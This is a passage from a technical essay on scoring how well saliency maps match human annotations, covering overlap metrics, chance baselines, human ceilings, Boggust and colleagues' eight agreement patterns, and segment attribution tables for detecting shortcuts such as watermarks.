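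*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) compares a language model's explanations with an outside reference, which requires only the model's text output. Patil trained simple linear classifiers on the same tasks and used their word weights to find words that supported or contradicted a label. When DeepSeek-R1 classified a text correctly, its explanation tended to mention more supporting words and fewer contradicting ones than when it was wrong. Patil states clearly that this doesn't measure faithfulness. The linear classifiers show which words predict the label in the data, and a model can mention such a word without relying on it.

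LIME and sufficient input subsets still work on a closed model that returns probabilities, though they can be expensive because they need many runs. If the model returns only labels, an analyst can mask words and count how often the label changes. Prompted rationales are a quick way to find candidate words. The analyst asks the model for its evidence, removes those words, and checks whether the label changes more often than it does after removing random words.

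## Scoring the overlap

Overlap scores start from the number of features that S and G share, and they differ in what they divide it by. Boggust and colleagues use three scores. Vertical bars stand for the number of features in a set:

- Intersection over union: IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|, the shared features divided by the features in at least one of the sets.
- Ground truth coverage: GTC = |G ∩ S| / |G|, the share of the annotated features that are also salient. Machine learning researchers call this recall.
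- Saliency coverage: SC = |G ∩ S| / |S|, the share of the salient features that are also annotated, known elsewhere as precision.

Each score runs from 0, when the sets have nothing in common, to 1.

Suppose a box of 2,000 pixels surrounds a dog in a photograph. A saliency method picks out 1,000 pixels, of which 600 lie in the box. Together the two sets cover 2,000 + 1,000 − 600 = 2,400 pixels. IoU is therefore 600/2,400 = 0.25, GTC is 600/2,000 = 0.30, and SC is 600/1,000 = 0.60. Most of the salient pixels are in the box, but they cover less than a third of it.

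### Two scores fix the third

The size of the union is |G| + |S| − |G ∩ S|. Dividing this by the size of the overlap gives

1/IoU = |G|/|G ∩ S| + |S|/|G ∩ S| − 1 = 1/GTC + 1/SC − 1

For the dog, 3.33 + 1.67 − 1 = 4, and 1/4 is 0.25. The formula holds whenever the sets share at least one feature, so any two of the scores determine the third.

Two models can have the same IoU but very different GTC and SC. A model that relies on a quarter of the box and nothing else has a GTC of 0.25, an SC of 1 and an IoU of 0.25. A model that relies on the whole box, plus three times as many pixels outside it, has a GTC of 1, an SC of 0.25 and the same IoU. The first model may be recognising the dog from its face, which few people would object to, while the second depends heavily on context. GTC and SC are the better choice if there is room for only two numbers.

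### Limits set by size

The overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two sets, so GTC cannot exceed |S|/|G|. Neither can IoU when S is the smaller set. For the dog, this limit is 0.5, because even if all 1,000 salient pixels had been inside the box, they would have covered only half of it.

This matters most when the cut-off keeps the same number of pixels in every image. In a close-up where the box covers 8,000 pixels, 1,000 salient pixels give a GTC of at most 0.125. The model will seem to use less of the dog in close-ups than in distant shots, even if it relies on the same features in both. Boggust and colleagues consider such cut-offs acceptable when the annotations are similar in size, as in normalised medical images. When sizes vary a lot, they prefer a cut-off based on the saliency values or the model's behaviour.

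For a box of n pixels, *Restricting the Flow* (2020) instead measures the share of the n highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the box. S and G are then the same size, so GTC equals SC and both can reach 1. The researchers excluded every image whose box covers 33% or more of the picture, because almost any saliency map scores well on a large box. This left 11,849 images from ImageNet's validation set.

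### What a map would score by chance

A score means little without its chance level. If a program picked 1,000 pixels at random, about 200 of them would land in the dog's box, because the box covers 20% of the image. SC would average 0.20 and GTC 0.10. If the box covered 80% of the image, the program's SC would average 0.80. The model's SC of 0.60 is three times the chance level for the smaller box, but it would be below chance for the larger one.

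Features chosen at random have an expected SC of |G|/N and an expected GTC of |S|/N, where N is the number of features in the input. *READ* (2026) applies the same reasoning to video, using the share of frames that belong to an annotated step as the expected score for a frame chosen at random.

A map that marks the whole image is a stronger baseline for IoU than random pixels. Its IoU equals the box's share of the image, which is 0.20 for the dog. That is not far below the model's 0.25, while 1,000 random pixels would get about 0.07.

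Researchers often report a score as a multiple of chance. For the dog, SC and GTC are both three times chance, and the two multiples always agree because each equals N|G ∩ S| / (|G||S|). But multiples have size limits too. SC can reach five times chance on a box covering 20% of the image and only 1.25 times chance on one covering 80%. Subtracting the chance level and rescaling avoids this:

Corrected SC = (SC − |G|/N) / (1 − |G|/N)

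The dog's SC of 0.60 becomes 0.5, and an SC of 0.90 on the large box would also become 0.5. A random map scores 0 on both. The corrected score still reaches 1 only if S fits inside G.

#### Measuring chance instead of calculating it

These formulas assume that a map without information is a scatter of random pixels. Real saliency maps have more structure. Some highlight whole regions, and many come from a coarse grid enlarged to the size of the image. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, therefore recommend measuring the chance level. They generate random maps, apply the same cut-off and scoring procedure as for real maps, and average the scores.

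Han and Kim's models use ultrasound videos to estimate how much of the blood in the heart's left ventricle each beat pumps out. G is an expert's tracing of the ventricle, and the score is SC. The measured chance level was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children. Han and Kim attribute the difference to children's ventricles taking up less of the grid. A simple area ratio would presumably also reflect this, but it can miss details of the procedure. They divided each frame into a 7 × 7 grid and counted a cell as annotated if more than 20% of it lay inside the tracing. The annotated cells will usually cover a larger share of the frame than the tracing does, so using the tracing's area would give too low a chance level.

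An overlap score well above chance does not show how much a model depends on the annotated region. The two networks that Han and Kim tested on adults scored 3.55 and 4.20 times chance, a difference of 18%. Han and Kim then replaced the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan. This changed the first network's prediction twice as much as replacing an equally large area elsewhere, and the second network's six times as much. In 62% of cases, replacing either the ventricle or the region the saliency map had picked hardly changed the first network's prediction, yet the overlap in those cases was still 3.39 times chance.

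(The 18% itself deserves some suspicion. The two networks needed different saliency methods, so their scores are not strictly comparable.)

#### Objects in the middle of the picture

Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a map can beat random pixels without depending on what is in the picture. Suppose the dog's image is 100 by 100 pixels and the box is 50 wide, 40 high and exactly in the centre. A centred patch 40 wide and 25 high contains 1,000 pixels, all inside the box. Its SC is 1, its GTC 0.5 and its IoU 0.5, so it beats the model on all three scores.

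Fixed boxes also do surprisingly well on real photographs. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) compares several ways of locating the labelled object in ImageNet pictures. A box that always sits in the centre had an error rate of 46.3%, and boxes derived from plain gradients had 41.7%. The gradients were therefore only 4.6 percentage points better than a method that ignores the image.

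*XRF-to-Optical Field-of-View Localization with Vision Language Models* (2026) is about finding the area of an X-ray scan within an optical image, but its three controls also suit saliency maps. The controls put a box of the right size in the centre of the image, in a random position, or at the average position of the correct boxes in the dataset. The last is usually the hardest to beat, because it reflects any habit in how people framed the pictures. To adapt it for saliency maps, an analyst can average the annotations from other images and keep the highest-scoring pixels, as many as S contains.

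### Relevance per pixel, outside and inside the box

IoU, GTC and SC all require a cut-off. The outside-inside relevance ratio, which Bach and colleagues used to measure reliance on context, works directly with saliency scores. If Rₚ is the relevance of pixel p, the ratio is

μ = (mean of Rₚ over the pixels outside the box) / (mean of Rₚ over the pixels inside the box)

The value is low when the relevance is concentrated on the object and high when the model uses a lot of context.

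To make the result comparable with the other scores, we can give each salient pixel in the dog's picture a relevance of 1 and every other pixel 0. Outside the box, 400 of 8,000 pixels are salient, so the mean is 0.05. Inside, 600 of 2,000 are, so the mean is 0.30. The ratio of the outside mean to the inside mean is 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17. If the 1,000 salient pixels were chosen at random, both means would be about 0.10 and the ratio would be about 1.

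The chance level is 1 for the large box as well, since random pixels are equally dense everywhere. The ratio therefore corrects for the size of the box in a way that SC does not. When all salient pixels count equally, it contains the same information as SC and the box's share of the image, g:

μ = [(1 − SC) / (1 − g)] / [SC / g]

With an SC of 0.60, μ is 0.17 if the box covers 20% of the image and 2.67 if it covers 80%.

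The ratio μ compares average relevance per pixel outside and inside the box, so it can be below 1 even when most of the relevance lies outside. For example, if a box covers 10% of an image and contains 25% of the relevance, the average pixel inside is three times as relevant as the average pixel outside, and μ is 0.33. But 75% of the relevance is still outside the box. The total relevance in each region is a better measure of whether the model relies mostly on context.

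The means in the outside-inside ratio are also sensitive to extreme values. *Restricting the Flow* rejects a related measure, the share of all relevance that falls inside the box, for this reason. On one standard network, that measure ranked plain gradients as the best method because a few pixels with extreme scores dominated the sum. Negative scores can also cancel out positive ones and bring the ratio's denominator close to zero. Bach and colleagues describe the ratio in terms of positive relevance, so an analyst should set negative scores to zero before computing it.

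The ratio has no upper limit, so its average over images is unreliable. If one image has a ratio of 0.1 and another a ratio of 10, the average is about 5, although the two differ from 1 by the same factor in opposite directions. The median or the average of the logarithms is safer. Bach and colleagues calculated the ratio for each of PASCAL VOC's 20 categories and found large differences between them. One classifier, for example, relied heavily on context to recognize boats.

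### Scoring words

The same formulas work for text, with words in place of pixels. Suppose an annotator marks four words in a review, a saliency method picks three, and two are in both sets. The union has five words, so IoU is 2/5 = 0.40. GTC is 2/4 = 0.50 and SC is 2/3 = 0.67.

Researchers who work with text more often report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to

F1 = 2|G ∩ S| / (|G| + |S|)

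In the example, this is 4/7, or 0.57. The denominator counts shared words twice, so it equals |G ∪ S| + |G ∩ S|. Dividing the top and bottom by |G ∪ S| gives

F1 = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU)

For a single text, F1 is IoU on a different scale. It is higher than IoU except at 0 and 1, where they are equal, and the two always rank texts in the same order. An F1 of 0.57 in one paper and an IoU of 0.40 in another may describe the same overlap.

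IoU and F1 rank models the same way on any single review, but their averages can rank models differently. Suppose one model has an IoU of 0 on one review and 1 on another, while a second model has 0.45 on both. The first has the higher average IoU (0.50 against 0.45), but the second has the higher average F1 (0.62 against 0.50). F1 gives partial matches higher scores than IoU does, so averaging F1 favours models that are consistently mediocre.

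Some papers also use IOU-F1, which counts a match only if the IoU reaches a threshold such as 0.5. The review above would count as a complete miss. If the third salient word had also been among the marked ones, the IoU would have been 0.75 and the review would have counted as a full match. Because a single word can change the result this much, IOU-F1 can exaggerate small gaps between models.

The area under the precision-recall curve measures overlap without requiring a single cut-off for the word scores. An analyst moves the cut-off from strict to lenient, records precision and recall at each step, and calculates the area under the curve. The area is large if the words people marked have the highest scores. Its chance level is roughly the share of words that people marked, so a value of 0.4 is well above chance when people marked 10% of the words but below chance when they marked half.

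These measures can produce opposite rankings of how well two models agree with people. Muscato and colleagues trained two hate speech models in nearly the same way, one on majority-vote marks and one on graded marks, and both classified 70.4% of the English posts correctly. The graded model scored much higher on IOU-F1, at 0.498 against 0.141, but the majority-vote model scored much higher on area under the curve, at 0.745 against 0.435. Their word-level F1 scores were fairly close, at 0.552 and 0.504.

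Chance affects scores more in short texts than in photographs. A program that picks three words at random from a 20-word review with four marked words will hit at least two of the four about 9% of the time. An SC of 0.67 on one such review is therefore weak evidence, but an average of 0.67 over 500 reviews would be strong evidence that the match is not random. When annotators never mark "the" or "of", random words are also an easy baseline to beat, and random content words are a fairer one.

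### Graded maps and the human ceiling

Click maps and gaze maps give every pixel a score, so turning them into a set discards information. The usual alternative is Spearman's rank correlation. An analyst ranks all n pixels by importance, once for the model and once for people, and takes the difference dᵢ between the two ranks of each pixel. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

If people rank four patches 1, 2, 3, 4 and the model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, the squared differences add up to 2 and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A drawback of ρ is that it counts every pixel equally, so swapping the ranks of two pixels in an empty sky affects the result as much as a swap of the same size on a dog's face.

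Fel and colleagues divide each network's correlation by their human ceiling of 0.66 to allow for disagreement between people. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses the same method and calls a normalised score of 1 the human ceiling.

The name is misleading, because a model can in principle score above 1. The 0.66 is the correlation between maps from two halves of the players, and both maps are noisy because each averages only a few people. The network's map is compared with the average of all the players, which is less noisy, and the network adds no noise from the choice of players. Standard formulas from test theory, which treat differences between players as random noise, give a rough idea of the real limit. Combining the halves raises the reliability of the human map to 2 × 0.66/(1 + 0.66), or about 0.80. A model that perfectly captured what players have in common would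 have a correlation of about √0.80, or 0.89, with that map, and a normalised score of about 0.89/0.66, or 1.35.

The gap is larger when the ceiling comes from comparing individuals. In the social task that Christian and colleagues used, the ceiling was the correlation between two people's gaze, 0.27. On the same assumptions, a perfect model of what viewers have in common would have a correlation of about √0.27 = 0.52 with each individual's gaze, nearly twice the published ceiling. The best model reached 89% of the published ceiling but only about 47% of this higher limit.

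A loose ceiling affects claims like "this model is 89% as good as a person" and comparisons between datasets, but it doesn't affect the ranking of models, because every model's score is divided by the same number. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026), which compares models with brain activity, makes the same point about its own figures. Its best model reached 51% of the ceiling, but correcting the correlation for noise instead gives about 46%. The paper also warns against comparing each person with a group average that includes that person. With 61 participants, this would produce a correlation of about 0.13 even if the data were pure noise.

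For sets of pixels or words, an analyst can calculate a ceiling by scoring one annotator's marks against another's with the formula used for the model. If two annotators have an average IoU of 0.45, a model with an IoU of 0.40 matches human marks about as well as another annotator could be expected to.

#### The average click map

Rank correlation also needs a baseline that accounts for people's tendency to select the centre of the picture. Fel and colleagues averaged the ClickMe maps over many images, which produces a blob in the middle, and correlated this one map with the players' maps of individual images. Only 42 of the 84 networks they tested correlated better with the players' maps than the averaged map did.

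A network could rely on the dog's face and still score lower than the blob, so this result doesn't show that those networks ignore the object. Fel and colleagues think the blob is in the centre mainly because ImageNet's objects are, not because players like to click there. The average map therefore contains information about where objects tend to be. It is also smooth, whereas the networks' maps came from plain gradients, which are noisy, and noise lowers a correlation across all pixels. But the control does show that a positive correlation can't be treated as evidence that a network has found the same features as people in each particular image.

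A score can also include its own baseline. *Human versus Computer Vision* (2026) measures how often a map gives a higher value to a place where someone looked than to a comparison place, so chance is 0.5. If the comparison places come from anywhere in the image, a map that just favours the centre does well. The corrected version uses places where people looked in other images. These are just as central, so favouring the centre no longer helps.

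Baselines that depend on the image are harder to beat. Christian and colleagues compared their models with GBVS, a program from 2006 that highlights regions that stand out from the rest of the picture and uses no information about objects or captions. When people described the whole scene, the best model reached 89% of the ceiling but matched their gaze no better than GBVS did. The high percentage is therefore poor evidence that the model had learned anything special about where people look.

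### What to report with a score

A paper should give two baselines next to every overlap score. One is the chance level, calculated with the same cut-off and scoring procedure. The other is the score for a map that does not depend on the image, such as a patch in the centre or the average annotation. If several people annotated each input, the paper should also report how well they agreed with one another, and whether that figure compares individuals, halves of the group or averages.

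The scores should appear for more than one cut-off. In the dog's picture, they might change as follows:

| Salient pixels kept | Of these, in the box | SC | GTC | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Every row uses the same model and saliency scores. On ImageNet photographs of vehicles, Boggust and colleagues found the pattern shown in the first three rows, with stricter cut-offs raising SC and lowering GTC and IoU. The choice of cut-off hardly matters if one model beats another at every reasonable cut-off, but a paper should report any change in their order.

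Retraining the same model shows roughly how much of a difference in overlap is noise. Han and Kim trained one of their networks three times, changing only the random seed. The error was almost the same each time, but the overlap ranged from 0.46 to 0.52.

Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels on which S and G agree, is not worth reporting. For the dog, 600 pixels are in both sets and 7,600 are in neither, so accuracy is 0.82. A saliency map that marked no pixels would score 0.80. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) found that pixel accuracy separated saliency methods less clearly than IoU and F1 did, because it does not penalise wrongly marked pixels relative to the size of the object.

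The same paper plots the distribution of each score over individual images and marks the range that contains the middle half of the scores. This is much more informative than a mean, because a model with an IoU of 0.5 on every photograph has the same mean as one with 0.9 on half of them and 0.1 on the rest. The second model may be relying on the background in half its cases, so the low-scoring photographs are the ones to inspect.

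## Sorting cases by agreement and correctness

A prediction with a low overlap score can be correct or wrong, and an analyst would want to inspect these cases for different reasons. Boggust and colleagues therefore sort cases by both overlap and correctness. They distinguish four kinds of overlap, which gives eight patterns. The names, rules and examples in the table are theirs, but many of the possible explanations are not. "Relies on" means only that the saliency method selected those features.

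| Overlap | Prediction | Pattern | Example | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Correct | Human aligned | The model relies on almost the whole box around a truck and predicts "trailer truck" | It uses the same evidence as people; it uses a texture inside the box that people would ignore; the box is so large that most maps would match it |
| High IoU | Wrong | Confuser | The model relies on a moped but predicts "motor scooter" | The label is ambiguous or wrong; the model can't tell two similar objects apart |
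| High SC, low GTC | Correct | Sufficient subset | The model relies on "complex", "aroma", "chocolate" and "vanilla" and predicts a high aroma score | These words are enough for people too; the cut-off hides other words the model used |
| High SC, low GTC | Wrong | Insufficient subset | The model relies on "vague" and "odor" and predicts an aroma score of 0.3, but the reviewer gave 0.6 | The model missed "caramel malt" and "noble hops"; the reviewer's score doesn't fit the text |
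| Low IoU | Correct | Sufficient context | The model relies on a helmet and predicts "snowmobile" | A shortcut; legitimate context; an incomplete annotation; an inaccurate saliency map |
| Low IoU | Wrong | Distractor | The model relies on "metal", "corn" and "nothing awesome" and predicts a low aroma score, although the marked words about the smell are positive | The model uses opinions about other aspects of the beer; the annotators missed words about the aroma |
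| High GTC, low SC | Correct | Context dependent | The model relies on a streetcar and the tracks and predicts "streetcar" | The tracks are useful extra evidence; the model would fail without them; a coarse saliency map spills over the edge of the box |
| High GTC, low SC | Wrong | Context confusion | The model relies on a truck and the field next to it and predicts "harvester" | The field misled the model; the model misclassified the truck itself and the field mattered little |

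### One pattern, several explanations

When a prediction is wrong but the overlap is high, the problem may be the label. Many people would struggle to say whether a photograph shows a moped or a motor scooter, and Boggust and colleagues describe such ambiguous labels as a known problem with ImageNet. They also mention a picture of a truck clearing snow, which is labeled "snowplow" but which the model classified as "pickup". The truck may well be both. Retraining the model would be the wrong response in either case because its answer is defensible.

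The four patterns with a wrong prediction have another complication, at least for photographs. Boggust and colleagues calculate saliency for the label the model predicted, while people marked the object that the correct label names. For the truck next to a field, S is the evidence for "harvester" and G is the truck. High GTC therefore means that the pixels on the truck supported "harvester", not that the model found the evidence for "trailer truck" and ignored it. A second saliency map, calculated for the correct label, would help show whether it did.

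The beer model doesn't have this problem because it predicts a score, but whether a prediction counts as correct depends on an arbitrary margin. If a reviewer gave 0.6, a prediction of 0.56 counts as correct and one of 0.54 counts as wrong. A small change in the output can therefore move a review from "human aligned" to "confuser" even if the model relied on the same words.

"Sufficient context" is the pattern most likely to contain shortcuts, but it also has the widest range of other explanations. Boggust and colleagues also describe a model that recognises a mountain bike from the cyclist's helmet and uniform, and one that recognises an electric locomotive from the train tracks. Tracks are decent evidence of a train, but not that the train is electric. The overlap score is the same for three problems that need different fixes. If the model fails on locomotives without tracks, the developers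 may need different training data. If the annotators overlooked part of the locomotive, the annotation needs correcting, and if the saliency map is wrong, the analyst needs another method.

Boggust and colleagues write that ideally all cases would be "human aligned". I don't think this is the right ideal for the annotations they use. A model that recognises a dog from its face would be classed as "sufficient subset", and a perfect match on the beer reviews would require the model to rely on "the" and "of".

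A large number of "human aligned" cases may also result from training. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) describes a way to fine-tune models so that their explanations move towards or away from human masks, while controlling for changes in performance.

### Where the rules overlap

The eight groups overlap, although their names make them sound separate. The union of S and G is at least as large as either set, so IoU cannot exceed GTC or SC. If GTC or SC is low, IoU must be low too. With the same cut-off for all three scores, every correct case in "sufficient subset" or "context dependent" also fits "sufficient context". Likewise, every wrong case in "insufficient subset" or "context confusion" also fits "distractor".

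Suppose a model correctly recognises a dog from 1,500 pixels on its face, all inside a box of 10,000 pixels. SC is 1, and GTC and IoU are both 0.15. The high SC and low GTC make this case a "sufficient subset", but the low IoU also makes it "sufficient context", although the model used no context.

Boggust and colleagues seem to mean something narrower, since they say that S and G share no words in the "sufficient context" beer reviews. But they don't specify an order for applying the rules or numerical cut-offs for "high" and "low". In their appendix, they explain that suitable cut-offs depend on the saliency method and on how the analyst turns its scores into a set, and they recommend choosing them based on the distribution of scores.

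That makes the patterns relative. If "high" means the top quarter of IoU scores, a quarter of the images will count as high even if the model relies mostly on the background. Separate cut-offs for each score can also make one image fit two conflicting patterns. Suppose most images have a GTC of 0.9 and an SC of 0.2, which gives an IoU of about 0.20. An image with a GTC of 0.4 and an SC of 1 has an IoU of 0.40. Its IoU is high and its GTC is low compared with the others, so a correct prediction would be both "human aligned" and a "sufficient subset".

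A simple repair is to drop IoU and sort by GTC and SC alone:

- Both high: human aligned or confuser.
- High SC, low GTC: sufficient or insufficient subset.
- High GTC, low SC: context dependent or context confusion.
- Both low: sufficient context or distractor.

With one fixed cut-off for each score, every case falls into exactly one pattern, though cases near a cut-off will still be hard to classify.

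Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, handle borderline cases by leaving gaps between low scores (up to 0.25), medium scores (0.35 to 0.65) and high scores (from 0.75). A map with high GTC and low SC overestimates the object, one with low GTC and high SC underestimates it, and one with medium values for both is partially aligned. They also exclude over- and underestimating maps with an IoU below 0.05. These bands suit an experiment that needs clear examples, but they leave many images without a category, which is a problem for an audit.

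They also show how much the saliency cut-off matters. In the earlier table of cut-offs for the dog's picture, the map underestimates the dog with 500 salient pixels (SC 0.80, GTC 0.20); fits none of the three types with 1,000 (0.60 and 0.30); is partially aligned with 2,000 (0.50 for both); and overestimates the dog with all 10,000. An analyst should therefore check whether a case stays the same type under several reasonable cut-offs before explaining it.

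### Two experts use the patterns

Boggust and colleagues tried the patterns with two experts. One was the dermatologist described earlier, who spent 30 minutes with the skin lesion classifier. The researchers had trained this model on images from a 2016 melanoma challenge, and its accuracy was 0.822 on balanced classes. S consisted of the five image patches that LIME ranked highest for the predicted label.

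The dermatologist began to trust the model after seeing "human aligned" images of cancerous lesions. "Sufficient subset" images caused some concern because the model did not use parts of the lesion that had meaningful signs of cancer. In "context dependent" images, the model relied on both the lesion and the skin around it, and the dermatologist wondered whether it had detected changes that doctors miss.

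But there were enough "sufficient context" and "distractor" images to make the dermatologist reject the model. In these images, the model relied on skin away from the lesion or on the artefacts described earlier.

The cut-off of five patches may explain some of the "context dependent" images. If a small lesion fills just one of five equal-sized patches, GTC is 1 and SC is 0.2, so the image counts as "context dependent" even if the model relied almost entirely on the lesion. The model may therefore have relied less on the skin around the lesion than it seemed to.

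The number of worrying images depends on the cut-offs too. If the tool applied the rules as worded, "sufficient context" would also have included images where the model relied only on part of the lesion.

The other expert was a machine learning researcher, who spent 45 minutes with a model that scores the appearance of beers from reviews. The researcher had helped develop sufficient input subsets, the saliency method used in the session, and had analysed its results on beer reviews before. Most reviews had high SC, so nearly all the salient words lay in the sentences that annotators had marked as about appearance. The researcher was reassured to find specific words such as "red", "copper" and "head" among them, and no stop words.

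This reassurance is partly circular, because human marks can't validate a saliency method. *ExSum* (2022) points out that if a model relies on a spurious correlation, a correct explanation should have a low alignment score.

The researcher also found problems, including the correct prediction from "beautiful" alone, which was among the "sufficient subset" reviews. General praise also caused wrong predictions elsewhere, which worried the researcher more. The researcher already knew that single positive words could lead to high scores, but had been slower to notice particular ones like "beautiful" when skimming a long, unsorted file of reviews.

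The "sufficient context" pattern had made the dermatologist reject a model. Among the reviews with this pattern, the researcher found faulty annotations they had never noticed before.

### How much the sessions establish

Finding the annotation errors is the best evidence that the patterns are useful. Anyone can check such an error by reading the review, without trusting the saliency method, and the researcher had missed these errors in earlier work. But the researcher might have found some of them just by looking at the same data again, without any sorting.

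Boggust and colleagues suggest that the dermatologist might have missed the model's reliance on background if the images had come in random order. The session didn't include random viewing for comparison, which weakens the case for sorting. How likely the dermatologist was to miss the problem depends on how common it was. If it affected 10% of images, a random sample of 30 would contain at least two examples about 82% of the time. If it affected 1%, that would happen about 4% of the time. Sorting is therefore most useful for rare problems.

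Boggust and colleagues also didn't check the experts' conclusions against the model's behaviour. They know that the artefacts occur only in benign images, which makes a shortcut plausible. But they didn't report whether adding an artefact to a melanoma image changes the prediction, or whether altering the skin around a lesion does. The dermatologist's suspicion about the artefacts and hope about the surrounding skin are both based on comparing a saliency map with an outline.

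The sessions involved only two experts, one of whom had helped create the method. They show that the patterns can lead people to interesting cases, but not how often people interpret those cases correctly. MIT News made a stronger claim, that combining such insights could help a user "quickly and quantitatively determine" whether a model is trustworthy and ready to deploy. The sessions offer little support for this. The dermatologist reached a quick verdict on the model, but nobody tested whether the verdict was right.

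### How people judge the same overlaps by eye

Zhao and colleagues used three of the overlap types in a larger study, with 90 participants. The study was about how people perceive saliency maps, so its categories did not take correctness into account. Each person judged 60 cases, 20 of each type. In each case, they saw a photograph with a curve around the object, along with nine versions of one saliency map with different display settings. They selected every version that they thought captured the object.

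One group saw masks, which show only whether each pixel is above a cut-off, while the others saw contour lines or heatmaps. People were more willing to accept maps that overestimate the object than maps that underestimate it. An analyst who sorts images by eye may therefore be too lenient towards "context dependent" cases and too harsh on "sufficient subset" cases. This would often be a mistake, since a model that relies only on a dog's face is usually less worrying than one that also relies on the lawn.

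(The instructions may explain part of this preference. They asked whether the salient regions covered most of the object, were mostly limited to it and included its most characteristic parts. Participants were judging the match between a map and an object, not whether the model had good evidence.)

The type of display also affected how many versions participants accepted. For each 0.1 increase in IoU, they accepted about 0.8 more versions with heatmaps and 0.9 more with contour lines, but only 0.4 more with masks. For one picture of a polar bear, one participant accepted six heatmaps, while another accepted only three masks of the same saliency map. The participant who saw heatmaps seems to have overlooked faint areas around the bear, which a mask either shows at full strength or removes.

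Sorting by formula avoids the inconsistency of human judgement, but because S is a mask, it treats a barely salient pixel the same as the most important one in the picture. Analysts should look at the original scores before they interpret a pattern.

### Finding the label that fits a region

The eight patterns require annotations, which most real datasets lack. Boggust and colleagues also built a tool that lets an analyst mark a region of a single picture. The tool computes a saliency map for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels and returns the labels whose maps best match the region.

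They tried it on a photograph of a person with an otterhound. Marking the dog's face and body returned three dog breeds, though not "otterhound". Marking just the head, or just the snout, still returned breeds. Marking the person's hat returned "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet", while marking the hand returned "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar". Marking a stone wall in the background returned rock-related labels, such as "cliff".

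The results for the hand are a useful lead, because hands often appear in photographs of cleavers and notebooks but are not part of either object. They are not yet evidence of a shortcut. The tool always returns the best matches, and with 1,000 labels some maps will match a region fairly well by chance. The maps also came from plain gradients, so a good match for "cleaver" doesn't mean the model would predict a cleaver whenever it was given a picture of a hand.

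### Tables of named regions

Low overlap alone doesn't show whether the salient region is a helmet, a snowy field or a watermark. A newer method, introduced by Hinns and Martens (2025) in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, distinguishes these cases with segment attribution tables, which list how salient named parts of the image are across many photographs. The tables don't use the eight patterns, but they address the same problem of summarising more saliency maps than anyone could inspect.

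A segmentation model first finds regions with names such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark". The score of region i in one image is its average saliency per pixel:

āᵢ = (1/Zᵢ) Σₚ MᵢₚAₚ

Here Aₚ is the saliency of pixel p, Mᵢₚ is 1 if the pixel is in region i and 0 otherwise, and Zᵢ is the number of pixels in the region. Hinns and Martens take the absolute value after averaging, so positive and negative evidence within a region can cancel out. They then rank the regions in each image and combine the results across images.

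The method used to combine saliency scores across images affects which regions stand out. Suppose a watermark appears in 15 of 100 images, with an average saliency of 0.010 in those images, and the eyes are visible in 90, with an average of 0.004. "Relative" aggregation averages only over images that contain the region, so the watermark ranks first. "Absolute" aggregation counts a missing region as zero, so the eyes rank first, with 0.0036 against 0.0015 for the watermark. Relative aggregation is therefore better for finding a rare shortcut, and absolute aggregation is better for describing what the model usually relies on.

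Using names also helps when a shortcut appears in different positions across images. Hinns and Martens compare their segment attribution tables with SpRAy, an earlier method that groups similar saliency maps. They argue that SpRAy would probably put watermarks in different corners into separate groups, because it depends mainly on position. Their tables would list them all under "watermark".

#### Testing the tables on known shortcuts

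In one test, Hinns and Martens used photographs of six actions. The training set shows each action in a typical setting, such as a rock wall for climbing or water for diving, and the test set shows the actions elsewhere. They trained one network on the training set and another on a mixture that included some of the test photographs, with random cropping and flipping. For climbing, diving and fishing, the person was more important to the second network than to the first, and settings such as rock and water were generally less important. But the person ranked first in importance in only one of the six combinations of these three actions and two networks.

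The tables changed in the expected direction. But the second network was still biased, though less than the first, and its training differed in more than one way, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the settings.

The other test gives a better idea of how sensitive the method is. Hinns and Martens trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and added watermarks to different shares of the zebra images, each in a random corner. When they had marked 15% of the zebras, the tables clearly showed the watermark's influence. Accuracy on images without watermarks stayed fairly stable until more than 25% of the zebras were marked.

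When the watermark rate in training was about 25%, the watermark had an average rank of 2.3 among the regions, but removing it from the test images changed accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. At a higher rate, its average rank rose to about 1.5 and removing it changed accuracy by 50 points. The network then classified every image with a watermark as a zebra and every image without one as a horse.

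Hinns and Martens see the gap between the two measures as a benefit, because the tables reveal a shortcut before accuracy falls. That is plausible, since a network can learn the watermark and still recognise an unmarked zebra by its other features. But the gap could also mean that the saliency maps exaggerate the watermark's influence. A horse with a watermark would be a harder test than a zebra without one, because the watermark and the animal would point to different labels.

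The test also doesn't show that the tables can reveal a shortcut nobody suspects. Hinns and Martens gave the segmentation model a list of twelve regions to look for, in which they had replaced "neck" with "watermark". For their ImageNet examples, they asked ChatGPT to suggest regions characteristic of each label and then edited the lists. The segmentation model can choose regions by itself, but a shortcut it fails to detect or name will be missing from the table.

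Detection can also distort the ranking. On 100 photographs of chihuahuas, six saliency methods largely agreed about which regions mattered, and the method that Hinns and Martens discuss in detail ranked parts of the face highest. They warn that this agreement can be misleading, because absolute aggregation ranks undetected regions last. Regions that the segmentation model often finds will therefore tend to rank higher with any saliency method.

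An analyst could combine the tables with the eight patterns, for example by comparing a table for the "sufficient context" photographs of snowmobiles with one for all snowmobile photographs. If "helmet" ranked far higher in the first table, the analyst could then test that feature by removing or adding it.

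## Testing whether a disagreement is a shortcut

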